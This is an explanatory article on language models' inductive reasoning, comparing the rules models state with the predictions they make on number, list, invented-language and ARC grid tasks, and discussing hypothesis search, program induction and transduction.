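# Stated rules and actual predictions in the inductive reasoning of language models

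## What is the difference between stating a rule and following one?

Inductive reasoning moves from particular cases to a general pattern that also covers unseen cases. Someone who bites into three green apples, finds them all sour and expects the fourth to be sour has reasoned inductively. The conclusion can be false even if every observation was true, whereas in deduction true premises guarantee the conclusion. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) therefore describes deduction as deterministic and induction as probabilistic.

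Large language models can do something that looks like induction within a single prompt. Given a few worked input-output examples and a new input, a model will often produce the fitting output without having been trained on the task and without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call the worked examples demonstrations. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the kind of in-context learning relevant here. Each pair in a set of demonstrations D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)} satisfies y = f(x), where f is a rule that can be put into words. The model has to give the output for a new input x under the same f.

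A model can also be asked to write down f from the same demonstrations. We need to test whether the rule it writes describes whatever produced its answers. People who have worked out a rule can usually both state it and apply it, but this may not be true of language models.

### The tasks

The simplest tasks use number functions. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) drew whole numbers a and b between −20 and 20 and showed models five input-output pairs of the function f(x) = ax + b. This section uses one of their functions, f(x) = 20x − 13, as its example throughout. Three of its input-output pairs are (−10, −213), (9, 167) and (4, 67), and the correct answer for the query 15 is 287.

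In list transformations, the input and output are both lists of numbers. One rule in *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is [A, B, C] → [B+C, B+C, C], which turns [3, 4, 7] into [11, 11, 7]. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) favours lists because they avoid the perceptual difficulty of grid puzzles and because human performance has been measured on 100 such functions.

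The invented languages used to test language models come from an experiment on people. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) taught participants made-up words from a handful of examples, and the participants answered in coloured circles. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) explains that some words stand for a single circle, while others act as functions on the words around them. For example, in a grammar of the same type from *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), "dax fep" means the symbol for "dax" repeated three times. The version that researchers give to language models has 14 demonstrations and is called MiniSCAN.

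ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of puzzles on coloured grids that François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver must infer an abstract transformation from a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid (*FALSIFYBENCH*, 2026). A puzzle typically has two to five demonstration pairs, each side of a grid is 1 to 30 cells long, and every cell has one of ten colours (Li, Hu and colleagues, *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, 2024). The transformations draw on ideas such as symmetry, gravity and counting. MiniARC is a smaller variant on 5 × 5 grids.

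### Two routes to an answer

Direct prediction means answering the new case from the demonstrations without first writing a rule or any reasoning. In symbols, the model samples its answer from

p(y | x, D),

the probability of the output y given the query x and the demonstrations D. In the running example the prompt lists the number pairs, ends with the input 15, and leaves the model to write an output. The model never has to commit itself to any function.

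Rule-first prediction takes two steps. The model samples a rule h (for hypothesis) from p(h | D), and then samples the answer from

p(y | x, h, D).

The second expression includes D because of how Liu and colleagues prompt the model. They first ask it for a function that captures the relationship between inputs and outputs. They then give the model its own function, tell it to apply that function to the query, and print the demonstrations again so that it can copy their format. But the demonstrations also contain everything the model uses for direct prediction. A model that has written f(x) = 20x − 12 can still answer 287, because the prompt includes the number pairs and nothing in p(y | x, h, D) forces y to equal h(x).

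For an ideal probabilistic reasoner the two routes would lead to the same place. If the choice of rule does not depend on the query, the laws of probability give

p(y | x, D) = Σₕ p(h | D) · p(y | x, h, D),

where the sum runs over all the rules that the reasoner might write. A language model produces these quantities under different prompts, and nobody has built in a mechanism that makes them add up. Whether stating a rule changes the answer is therefore something to measure.

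Many experiments use a looser arrangement called chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes some reasoning and then its answer in one response. Zheng and colleagues write this as the probability of the reasoning given x and D, times the probability of the answer given the reasoning, x and D. Because the model already has the query when it writes its rule, it can fit the rule to that query, which it cannot do when it derives h from D alone.

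To make the answer depend only on the stated rule h, an experimenter has to remove the demonstrations. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) does this with an interpreter, a separate program that converts the written rule into an executable function and runs it on the query. The interpreter has no access to the demonstrations, so the rule must contain all the information needed. Work on ARC usually does this through program induction, in which the model writes a program that reproduces the demonstrations and a computer runs it on the new grid. Because the output comes from running the rule, it doesn't show what the model would have predicted by itself.

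### Right and wrong rules, right and wrong answers

A rule and an answer can each be right or wrong, which makes four cases. The table shows them for the query 15, with invented responses. Two cases have two lines each, because in them the answer may or may not match the rule.

| Stated rule | Output of that rule for 15 | Model's answer | Rule right? | Answer right? | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
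| 20x − 13 | 287 | 287 | yes | yes | yes |
| 20x − 13 | 287 | 277 | yes | no | no |
| 20x − 12 | 288 | 287 | no | yes | no |
| 19x + 2 | 287 | 287 | no | yes | yes, by luck |
| 21x − 13 | 302 | 302 | no | no | yes |
| 21x − 13 | 302 | 290 | no | no | no |

The second line could be an arithmetic slip. The third is stranger, because the model seems to have reached the right answer without using the rule it wrote. Zheng and colleagues give a real example. The demonstrations were lists such as [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] → [53, 73], the intended rule was to keep whatever follows the first 0, and the query was [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93]. The model, Llama 3.1 405B, described a rule about numbers larger than their right-hand neighbour and wrote it as a Python function. The function returns [89, 21, 53, 40] for the query, but the model answered [53, 40, 93], which is correct. The function doesn't fit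 the demonstrations either. For the first one, [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89], it returns a list that starts with 18, but the correct output starts with 41.

In the fifth line, the model states the rule 21x − 13 and then answers 302. Both are wrong, so it fails twice on a test of accuracy. But the result is good for someone who wants to find out what hypothesis the model is using, because 302 is the answer that the stated rule gives.

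### Three measurements

An experiment can test whether the model's stated rule is correct, whether its prediction is correct, and whether the two agree. From here on, "agreement" means the share of new inputs on which the model's prediction matches what its stated rule gives, whether or not either is correct.

The accuracy of a model's stated rules and the accuracy of its predictions are not enough to determine how often the two agree. Suppose that a model scores 50% on both over ten tasks with one query each, so it states the right rule in five tasks and predicts the right output in five. If these are the same five tasks, and in the other five the model's predictions match the wrong rules it stated, agreement is 100%. If instead the model predicts the wrong output in every task where it states the right rule, and the right output in the other five, where its stated rules give a different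 output, agreement is zero.

More generally, let r be the share of correct rules and q the share of correct predictions. A correct rule and a correct prediction always agree, and at least r + q − 1 of cases must have both. A correct rule and a wrong prediction never agree, and at least r − q of cases must have this combination. Agreement therefore lies between max(0, r + q − 1) and min(1, 1 − r + q), which is usually a wide range. In *MIRAGE*, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists of three numbers and scored it at 0.41 for stating rules and 0.68 for predicting outputs. If each rule is paired with one query from the same task, those scores are compatible with any agreement from 9% to 100%. Correlations between correct rules and correct predictions, such as the near-zero one that Liu and colleagues report for GPT-3.5-turbo, do not measure agreement either.

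Each accuracy score also depends on choices about how to mark a rule. For number functions, Liu and colleagues compared the coefficients a and b in the stated rule with the true ones. Zheng and colleagues ran the models' list functions on all available inputs and compared outputs, so functions that were written differently but behaved the same counted equally. For MiniSCAN, where the rules were in prose, they had another language model mark them (it matched human markers 97% of the time) and told it to reject any rule that failed to specify what a word does. Liu and colleagues were more lenient with their own invented language, where they accepted any rule containing "repeat" for a word meaning "repeat twice". A rule that reads only "repeat" therefore passes, but it does not determine an output, so it is impossible to check whether a prediction agrees with it.

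When testing predictions, the main choice is how many to collect. One right answer is weak evidence that a model follows a rule, so Qiu and colleagues report both raw accuracy, the average share of individual inputs the model gets right, and task accuracy, the share of tasks in which it gets every test input right. When GPT-4 answered list problems directly, its raw accuracy was 65.1% and its task accuracy was 39.6%. Qiu and colleagues note that direct answers do not guarantee that the model is following the underlying rule. A model's predictive behaviour is what it does over many new inputs, and it may not match any short rule.

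Some disagreement between a model's stated rule and its prediction may be due only to random sampling. In rule-first prediction, the model gives the rule and the answer in the same run, but in direct prediction the experimenter must get the rule from a separate prompt. Models often sample their output with some randomness, so even two requests for a rule can produce different rules.

### Many rules fit the same examples

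So far "the right rule" has meant 20x − 13, as if the demonstrations settled the matter. They do not. Consider

g(x) = 20x − 13 + c(x + 10)(x − 9)(x − 4).

The added term is zero at −10, 9 and 4, so g reproduces all three demonstrations for any c. With c = 1, it gives 1,937 for the query 15. Infinitely many such functions fit the demonstrations, and so does a list of the three pairs with "everything else gives 0". More demonstrations would rule out some of these alternatives but still leave infinitely many.

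If we also know that the function is a straight line, the pairs single out 20x − 13, because two points determine a line and the third confirms it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the prompt that asks for a rule specifies the form of the function, while the prompt for direct prediction contains only the pairs and a general instruction to solve the problem. The models therefore chose from a narrower set of candidates when they stated rules than when they predicted outputs, which might partly explain a mismatch between the two.

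Examples in the other formats can also fit more than one rule. Qiu and colleagues describe a list task whose early examples fit both "take the smallest item" and "take the first item", until a later example rules out the smallest. In Liu and colleagues' invented language, "lug" means blue, and the demonstration "lug bluf" → "blue blue" leaves open whether "bluf" doubles the last word or the whole sentence so far. Only a longer demonstration, "lug walm dax bluf" → "blue blue blue green green", shows that it doubles just the last word. Qiu and colleagues did not test MiniSCAN on longer commands because its few demonstrations could allow several readings of those commands.

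Li and colleagues sampled programs for ARC puzzles and found that about 9% of those that reproduced all the demonstrations gave a wrong output for the test grid. That share probably understates the problem, because a program can differ from the designer's rule and still happen to give the right output for the one test grid.

A rule is valid if it reproduces the demonstrations, and intended if it is the one the task designer had in mind. A model that states a valid but unintended rule has not made a reasoning error, though most scoring schemes count it as one. Telling two valid rules apart requires a discriminating input, which is a new input on which they give different outputs. For 20x − 13 and its cubic alternative, 15 is such an input.

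### Induction, abduction and the words used here

Researchers have not settled on names for stating a rule and following one. He and Chen (2025) note in their survey, *From Reasoning to Learning*, that scholars define induction and abduction differently. He and Chen follow the philosopher Charles Peirce, for whom abduction produces an explanation, deduction draws its consequences and induction tests them. Liu and colleagues also call stating a rule "abduction", but they use "induction" for answering from examples. They acknowledge that several similar papers use "induction" for stating a rule.

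| Work | Writing the rule | Answering the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | abduction | induction from examples alone, deduction from a given rule |
| Li and colleagues, *MIRAGE* | induction | deduction |
| He and Chen | abduction | deduction |
| Li and colleagues, on ARC | induction, which includes running the rule | transduction, if there is no explicit rule |

Terminology can differ even between closely related benchmarks. *DiARC* (2026) describes ARC as a test of rule induction and MiniARC, a smaller version of ARC, as a test of abductive reasoning.

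Here, "inductive reasoning" means getting from demonstrations to new cases by any route. A model's "stated rule" is what it writes when asked for the pattern. The term "abduction" appears only where a source's own wording matters. As in work on ARC, "program induction" means writing a program and running it, and "transduction" means predicting the output without producing a reusable rule.

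## How is a model made to propose rules and test them?

The simplest way to get a stated rule is to show a model some demonstrations and ask it for the rule. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, tried this on 24 language tasks, such as forming plurals, negating sentences and making casual phrases formal. Their prompt told the model that a friend had received an instruction and five inputs, and had written an output for each. It then listed the five pairs and ended with the words "The instruction was", leaving the model to finish the sentence.

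Honovich and colleagues scored each instruction by giving it to a model without the demonstrations and measuring how well that model did the task on new inputs, a score they call execution accuracy. Instructions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, averaged 43.6, while instructions written by people averaged 66.4. Those from the original GPT-3 averaged 6.5, and on some tasks it wrote no instruction. Some of InstructGPT's instructions were nearly right. For plurals, it wrote "Add 's' to the end of each word", which gives the wrong output for "box".

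The same InstructGPT model wrote the instructions and carried them out, so a low score could come from a bad instruction or from bad execution of a good one. The method also did not test an instruction on the five demonstrations before accepting it. Hypothesis search adds this test and usually has a computer do the execution instead of the model.

### The procedure

A search using the three number pairs from the previous section, (−10, −213), (9, 167) and (4, 67), with 15 as the new input, might run as follows.

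1. Ask the model for several candidate rules. Suppose it writes 21x − 13 and 19x − 4.
2. Turn each candidate into a function that a computer can run.
3. Run each function on the demonstrations. The function 21x − 13 gets all three wrong, and 19x − 4 gets only (9, 167) right.
4. Discard the failures, or show the model an error (for the input 4, the function 19x − 4 returned 72 instead of 67) and ask for a revision. Suppose the model now writes 20x − 13, which reproduces all three pairs.
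5. Run the surviving function on the new input. For 15 it returns 287.

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) presents a full version of this procedure for GPT-4, in which the model first states hypotheses in words and then turns them into Python programs. Starting with words lets the model capture the main idea of a transformation before it has to deal with the many details of a program. The second step is useful because a sentence may be ambiguous and is hard to check, while a computer can check a program by running it.

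For each ARC puzzle, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 hypotheses, with enough randomness to make them differ. Testing one hypothesis meant writing and revising eight programs, which could cost $1.50, so testing all 64 could have cost $96 per puzzle. They therefore had GPT-4 condense the 64 hypotheses to eight. GPT-4 then wrote eight programs for each of these and had three rounds to revise them. In each round, the researchers showed it either an error message or a demonstration that the program got wrong, with the expected and actual outputs. They took the answer from the first program that reproduced every demonstration or, if none did, from the one that reproduced the most.

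Condensing the hypotheses saves money but loses some of the correct ones. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* reports a rerun of the procedure with a later model, GPT-4o, on 100 list functions. GPT-4o wrote at least one correct hypothesis in 46.4% of trials, but a correct one remained after condensing in only 34.5%. Even with condensing, a trial could take up to 257 calls to the model. Unlike the original procedure, the rerun tested all the programs that tied for the top score on the demonstrations and averaged their accuracy, so the result did not depend on which came first.

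In both studies, the program does not have to follow the hypothesis. The prompt for writing code contains the demonstrations as well as the hypothesis, and in the rerun it presents the hypothesis only as optional guidance. In 37% of the trials where GPT-4o had written no correct hypothesis, a program still passed the test. Some of these passes were probably luck, since each trial had only one test input. But if such a program is correct, the hypothesis written before it poorly describes the rule that produced the answer.

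A model can also turn a correct hypothesis into a wrong program. For one ARC puzzle, a person wrote a hypothesis that mentioned "a color pattern on the left side". GPT-4 wrote a program that treated this as the first three columns, and the program failed. GPT-4's own hypothesis for the same puzzle mentioned a 3 × 3 coloured square on the left and led to a correct program.

### What the words and the code each add

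Wang and colleagues tested several versions of the procedure on 100 puzzles from ARC's training set.

| How GPT-4 reached the answer | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 17% |
| 64 programs, no hypotheses in words | 23% |
| 64 hypotheses condensed to eight, then programs | 30% |
| A person picks a correct hypothesis from GPT-4's 64, then programs | 33% |
| People write the hypotheses, then programs | 45% |

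Most of the gain from 23% to 30% on ARC may come from the error reports rather than from putting the hypothesis into words first, because the 30% includes three rounds of revision. Without revision, the same version solved 24%, one puzzle more than programs alone, and Wang and colleagues mention no revision rounds for programs alone. The evidence that stating hypotheses in words helps is stronger on list functions, where GPT-4 solved 59% of tasks by writing 64 programs and 69% by writing 64 hypotheses with one program for each. On a set of text-editing tasks that GPT-4 already did well, it scored 94.3% with or without the hypotheses.

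Running code greatly improved the results. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without programs, having it write the output grid itself from a hypothesis in words. It solved 19% of the puzzles, whether the hypothesis was its own or a person's. Turning the human-written hypotheses into Python programs raised this to 45%. So GPT-4 often had a good description of the rule and still gave the wrong grid.

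### Rules that GPT-4 could write but not apply

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu and colleagues studied this gap directly. They used GPT-4 on four sets of tasks:

- ACRE (100 tasks) shows which groups of objects switch on a light. The rule classifies each object as one that switches it on, one that does not, or undetermined.
- MiniSCAN (100 tasks) is the invented language from the previous section. The rule is a small grammar, and each line of it has a priority that settles which line applies first.
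- List functions (250 tasks) and MiniARC (130 tasks) call for a rule in ordinary words.

In each round, GPT-4 proposed up to five rules. An executor ran each rule on the demonstrations, and the one that reproduced the most demonstrations was kept. If it failed on some, GPT-4 was given those demonstrations with the expected and actual outputs and wrote new rules, for up to three rounds in all. The executor was a simple checker for ACRE and a grammar parser for MiniSCAN. For the other two datasets, GPT-4 translated each rule from words into a Python function, which a computer ran. The translation prompt did not contain the demonstrations, unlike the one in Wang and colleagues' procedure.

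Each cell of the table gives raw accuracy (by input) and then task accuracy (by whole task), in per cent.

| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 64.0 / 28.0 | 61.7 / 0.0 | 65.1 / 39.6 | 33.1 / 13.8 |
| One rule, no revision, run by the executor | 78.2 / 45.0 | 77.0 / 46.0 | 51.6 / 42.4 | 5.9 / 3.8 |
| Five rules per round, three rounds, run by the executor | 82.5 / 59.0 | 93.3 / 85.0 | 71.2 / 61.2 | 18.7 / 14.6 |
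| Rules from the search, applied by GPT-4 | 77.8 / 47.0 | 67.6 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 50.0 | 10.8 / 5.4 |

With the full search, GPT-4's rules beat its direct predictions in every comparison except raw accuracy on MiniARC. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some MiniARC tasks depend on matching patterns, which may suit direct prediction. The search needed reliable testing to work. When GPT-4, rather than an external executor, judged its attempts, its raw accuracy on MiniSCAN was 46.3%, worse than direct prediction.

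On MiniSCAN, the search averaged 6.3 model calls per task, compared with ten for direct prediction, because it applied one rule to all ten test inputs. On MiniARC, it averaged 27.2 calls compared with three, and cost 36.5 cents per task instead of 6.4.

The puzzling result is in the last line of the table, where GPT-4 received a rule from the search and a new input, without the demonstrations, and had to write the output. Its accuracy fell on all four sets, and on MiniSCAN its task accuracy fell from 85% to zero. Raw accuracy on MiniSCAN also fell, from 29.3% to 3.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 41.2% to 4.0% for Claude 2. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step, or taking a majority vote over five answers, did not close the gap.

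The fall from 85% to zero makes the problem look bigger than it is, because a MiniSCAN task counts as solved only if all ten outputs are right. If a model gets each output right with probability 0.676, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 2% of the time (0.676¹⁰). Raw accuracy is a better measure of the drop, and it fell by 25.7 points on MiniSCAN and by 4.7 to 7.9 points on the other three.

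Qiu and colleagues conclude that models fail to understand the rules they propose. But GPT-4 could get the same scores if it understood a grammar and made mistakes while applying it, just as a person who knows long multiplication can get a product wrong. Mistakes are easy to make in MiniSCAN because the solver has to rewrite a command several times in the right order. Qiu and colleagues say they do not expect a language model to match a parser. The result does show that a model that states a correct rule may still give answers that don't follow it, even when the rule is in the prompt and nothing else competes with it.

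### What an external executor settles

If a program I(h) implements the rule h, and the system answers each input x with I(h)(x), its answers always match the program, whether the rule is good or bad. For example, a program for 21x − 13 returns 302 for the input 15, and anyone who reads the program can see why. This is an advantage over direct prediction for a person who has to rely on the system's answers.

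But the answer matches the stated rule because a computer calculated it from that rule, so the match doesn't show whether the rule agrees with the model's own prediction. Suppose a search ends with 20x − 13 and returns 287. The model was not asked to predict the answer from the number pairs alone, and if it had been, it might have answered 287, 277 or anything else.

Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for direct predictions on the same tasks, and the scores show that these predictions often differed from the outputs of its executed rules. As in the previous section, the share of inputs on which they differ must be at least the gap between the two raw accuracies. For GPT-4's single, unrevised rule, this minimum is 14.2% on ACRE, 15.3% on MiniSCAN, 13.5% on list functions and 27.2% on MiniARC. The true figures could be much higher. On list functions and MiniARC, errors in translating the worded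 rule into Python may account for part of the difference.

On list functions and MiniARC, direct prediction was also right more often than the single rule. A person who read only that rule would have underestimated what GPT-4 could predict.

### What the filter selects

Testing on the demonstrations changes which rule the experimenter sees. Before the test, the model's statements follow the distribution p(h | D), in which some rules are common and others rare. The test removes every rule that fails a demonstration, however often the model writes it. Suppose that a model writes 21x − 13 in half of its attempts and 20x − 13 in one attempt out of fifty. In 64 samples, the chance of seeing 20x − 13 at least once is

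1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%.

If it does appear, the search returns it as the answer and drops 21x − 13. The returned rule fits the demonstrations, but the model may hardly ever propose it.

This is not a flaw if the aim is to solve the task. Wang and colleagues compare their method to importance sampling, a statistical technique that draws candidates from a convenient distribution and reweights them to represent a different one. GPT-4 proposes the candidates, and testing them against the demonstrations determines which are kept. Finding a correct hypothesis took many samples, and even with 64 samples, GPT-4 produced one for only 49 of the 100 ARC puzzles. The final rule therefore reflects both the model and the test, so it cannot be read as the hypothesis the model had all along.

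A model's proposals can also change without affecting its final score. In *ALBI*, Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026) had language models propose logic rules and tested the rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. They then replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with anonymous ones. Every model still solved every task, but needed 1.36 to 1.67 times as many rounds. Benterki and colleagues take this as evidence of robust symbolic reasoning. The extra rounds also suggest that the models' early proposals had depended partly on the names.

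Revision moves the stated rule further from the model's first idea. Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to patch a failed rule and seldom started again. In one task it first wrote "Remove the value 2 from the input list." After seeing an error, it changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contains it, and otherwise remove 2. The new rule fits the demonstration that the first one failed, but it is unlikely to be what the task's designer meant. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which works on a harder successor to ARC, points out that a failed demonstration may mean that the abstraction is wrong, whereas ordinary debugging looks for a software defect. If the error message reports only a wrong output, the model can't tell from it whether to fix the abstraction or the code.

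Fitting the demonstrations is also weaker evidence of the intended rule than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues found only one task in which a program reproduced every demonstration and then failed the test. In the rerun in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, programs that reproduced every demonstration failed the test about 71% of the time when GPT-4o had written no correct hypothesis, compared with about 2% when a correct hypothesis had survived the condensing step. Some trials had very few demonstrations, which many wrong programs can fit. Another language model compared the programs that passed the single test input with the true rule and judged 45.4% of them wrong, though it may have made mistakes.

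Proposing more rules per round does not always improve accuracy. On MiniSCAN, Qiu and colleagues got a raw accuracy of 98.2% with one rule per round and 93.3% with five. They suggest that choosing among more rules by their fit to the demonstrations may favour rules that generalise less well.

A strict filter can reject the intended rule if a demonstration contains a mistake, because a rule must reproduce every demonstration to pass, including the mistaken one. When Qiu and colleagues corrupted one of the eight demonstrations in each list task, GPT-3.5's task accuracy fell from 35.6% to 15.6%.

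### Newer models and other executors

Results on newer models are mixed. In *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried Qiu and colleagues' refinement loop on tasks from biology and chemistry, such as translating DNA with a scrambled genetic code. The loop lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average accuracy from 43.8% to 39.1% and raised GPT-4.1's and Claude 3.5 Haiku's by less than one point.

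Lin and colleagues used Python where a task allowed it, but otherwise the model applied each hypothesis itself, both when testing it and when answering. A model that applies rules unreliably may reject a good rule or choose a bad one, and may then misapply the rule it chose. Because the scores mix all of these errors, they do not show that newer models propose bad rules, and they are not a clean repeat of the experiment in which GPT-4 applied its own rules. They do suggest that the refinement loop loses much of its value without a reliable executor.

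*RLIE* (2025) gives another reason not to use a model as the executor. It argues that when a prompt contains many or conflicting rules, the model combines them in an unstable way and errors are hard to trace to any one rule. It instead combines the rules with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each rule an explicit weight.

Writing rules as code has limits too. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *ARCANA*, built 200 grid puzzles from real-world ideas such as melting ice, pulleys and candles on a cake. Their solving system, ConceptSIR, runs its rules as code because they consider rules in words too ambiguous to apply reliably to a grid. But some of the puzzles have rules that are simple for people and awkward to program, such as finding a cat and colouring its eyes, ears and tail red. Chen and colleagues therefore asked for the output grid directly when they compared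 models on the whole benchmark. A system that can only run code is limited to stating rules it manages to write as code, a restriction that doesn't apply to a model's direct predictions.

ConceptSIR solved 9 of 17 difficult puzzles, with one run per puzzle and up to five rounds of revision. Chen and colleagues chose mostly puzzles that models had rarely or never solved by direct prediction. The system does much more than run code, so the result does not measure how much running the code helps.

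As in the earlier studies, some programs reproduced every demonstration but failed on the new input. For the candle puzzle, some deleted parts of the candles in the test grid or drew inconsistent shadows. ConceptSIR therefore has a model inspect the program's output for the new input and reject results that look wrong or unnatural. This can catch errors that the demonstrations miss, but it makes the choice of rule depend on that input. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the ideas and inspected the outputs, while GPT-5.2 wrote and revised the programs. Both models therefore shaped the final program, and neither necessarily used its rule to predict the new grid.

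## Do writing a program and predicting the answer directly solve the same puzzles?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, which limits what we can learn by comparing its programs with its direct predictions. If the programs do better on a puzzle, the reason may be that GPT-4 was trained on more code than grids. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training two models on the same ARC puzzles. One writes a program for each puzzle (program induction), and the other predicts the output grid directly (transduction).

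### Two models, one set of puzzles

Training the models took far more puzzles than ARC contains, so Li and colleagues generated new ones from code. They first wrote 100 Python programs by hand, each solving one puzzle from ARC's training set. For each program, they also wrote a description of the puzzle and a function that produces random input grids. GPT-4o-mini recombined the descriptions into new ones and wrote code to match them, and running the code produced the demonstrations. The researchers threw out programs that gave different outputs on different runs, and programs that did arithmetic on the numbers standing for colours. The result was a set of 100,000 puzzles, each with a known program and a correct output.

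Both models began as copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with eight billion weights. Li and colleagues trained one copy to produce the program f and the other to produce the output grid y:

program writer: p(f | D, x)

grid predictor: p(y | D, x)

The program writer sees the new input x as well as the demonstrations D, so it could in principle fit its program to the grid it has to solve. Its programs open with a comment that gives the rule in words. In one case, the rule is that the output shows a bar for each colour, as high as the number of squares of that colour in the input.

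At test time, the program writer sampled 2,048 programs per puzzle. A computer ran them on the demonstrations, discarded those that gave wrong outputs and picked from the rest at random. The grid predictor gave the grids to which it assigned the highest probability. Each model had two attempts at each of 400 puzzles from ARC's public evaluation set. Li and colleagues also combined the two models, using a program if any reproduced the demonstrations and otherwise using the predicted grid.

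| Training puzzles | Program writer | Grid predictor | Combined | Most that both can have solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, with descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% | 5.07% |
| 100,000, with descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% | 7.53% |
| 400,000 from several sources, with other improvements | 38.00% | 43.00% | 56.75% | 24.25% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. The combined system can solve a puzzle only if at least one of the two models does, so the share that both solved is at most the sum of their scores minus the combined score. In the first row, the program writer solved about 44 puzzles and the grid predictor about 54, and at most about 20 of these were solved by both. More than half of each model's successes were therefore on puzzles that the other model failed.

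A small overlap is less surprising given that neither model solves many puzzles. If their successes were unrelated, they would overlap on only about 1.5% of the puzzles (0.1107 × 0.135). Two training runs of the same kind of model might also solve different puzzles by luck. To test this, Li and colleagues trained many models of each kind from different random starting points. Program writers tended to solve the same puzzles as other program writers, and grid predictors the same puzzles as other grid predictors, but the puzzles solved by the two kinds were not correlated. This is better evidence than the small overlap that some puzzles suit program writing and others suit direct prediction.

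### What the comparison holds fixed

Both models started from the same weights and trained on the same 100,000 puzzles, so neither had the advantage of a larger network or better examples. Li and colleagues note that the two methods should in theory converge with unlimited training data, because networks of this type can approximate any function. With the data they had, which puzzles a model could solve depended partly on whether it had learned to write a program or predict the answer directly.

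The two models still differed in how they were tested and trained. The program writer had thousands of attempts and could test each one on the demonstrations, while the grid predictor had no way to check its guess for a new grid. Li and colleagues also updated all the weights of the grid predictor but trained the program writer with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. Repeating the training from new starting points does not remove these differences.

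Which model scores higher depends heavily on which model writes the puzzle descriptions and how many programs are generated per puzzle. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions instead of GPT-4o-mini, the program writer gained 7.7 points and the grid predictor only 1.75, which put the program writer ahead. For a competition with a tight limit on computing, Li and colleagues cut the number of programs to fewer than 400 per puzzle. The program writer then solved 14% of the public puzzles and the grid predictor 32.25%.

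The experiment also cannot show whether a single model's programs and direct predictions differ, because the two came from different models. If the program writer solves a counting puzzle that the grid predictor fails, we know that the first model can write the program, but not what grid it would have predicted without one. Testing that would require getting both outputs from the same weights. The scores also count only correct grids, so they do not measure how often the programs and direct predictions agree.

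Still, the result is relevant to anyone who asks a model for its rule. If matched training can produce one model that writes good rules for some puzzles and another that predicts answers well for others, a single model that does both may also be better at writing rules for some puzzles and at predicting answers for others.

### Counting squares and judging shapes

Li and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that each illustrate one concept, to find out which puzzles suit which method. The model that writes programs did best on concepts such as counting, while the model that predicts the output grid directly did better on puzzles that required judging whether a shape was more horizontal or more vertical.

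A program for counting is short and always gives the right number. A program that judges the direction of a ragged shape is harder to write, because the programmer has to choose what to measure and what cutoff to use. A network can learn to make this judgement from examples without anyone defining it.

Li and colleagues also say that program writing is better at combining several concepts in one puzzle. The program writer loses this advantage on ConceptARC, where each puzzle involves only one concept, and they suggest this could explain why the grid predictor did well there.

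When the program writer is wrong, its program often shows how. In one puzzle, the program counted the purple cells and recoloured them according to the total: yellow for 1 to 10, green for 11 to 20, red for 21 to 30 and orange above that. This rule reproduced every demonstration but failed on the new grid. A person reading the comment at the top of the program could have guessed that the bands were made up to fit the examples.

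Voting can remove some of these errors. In about half of the puzzles where at least one program fitted the demonstrations but failed the test, most of the fitting programs gave the correct grid.

Neither method closely resembles the way people solve the puzzles. Li and colleagues sorted the puzzles into five groups by how many people had solved them. Their models did better than people on the hardest group and worse on the easiest. The best combined system scored 56.75%, compared with 60.2% for the average person and 97.8% for the best person.

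### Combining the methods in 2024

ARC Prize, an annual contest organised by François Chollet and others, gave its first prize for papers in 2024 to Li and colleagues. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries using only programs or only grid prediction scored around 40%, and that all the top entries combined the two methods.

The figure for programs fits other reported results. A brute-force search through programs in a specialised language scored 40% on the contest's private puzzles. Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% on a separate set by having GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle.

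The 40% figure for grid prediction is harder to accept. The teams MindsAI and the ARChitects had the two highest scores in the contest, 55.5% and 53.5%. Chollet and colleagues present both teams' methods as examples of test-time training, a way of improving grid prediction, and describe them without mentioning program search. If these descriptions are complete, grid prediction alone scored well above 40%.

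An entry by Akyürek and colleagues gives clearer support for combining methods. Li and colleagues report that adding their own models raised its score on the public puzzles from 47.1% to 61.9%. Those models included a grid predictor as well as a program writer, so not all of the gain came from adding programs.

### What the leading systems produce

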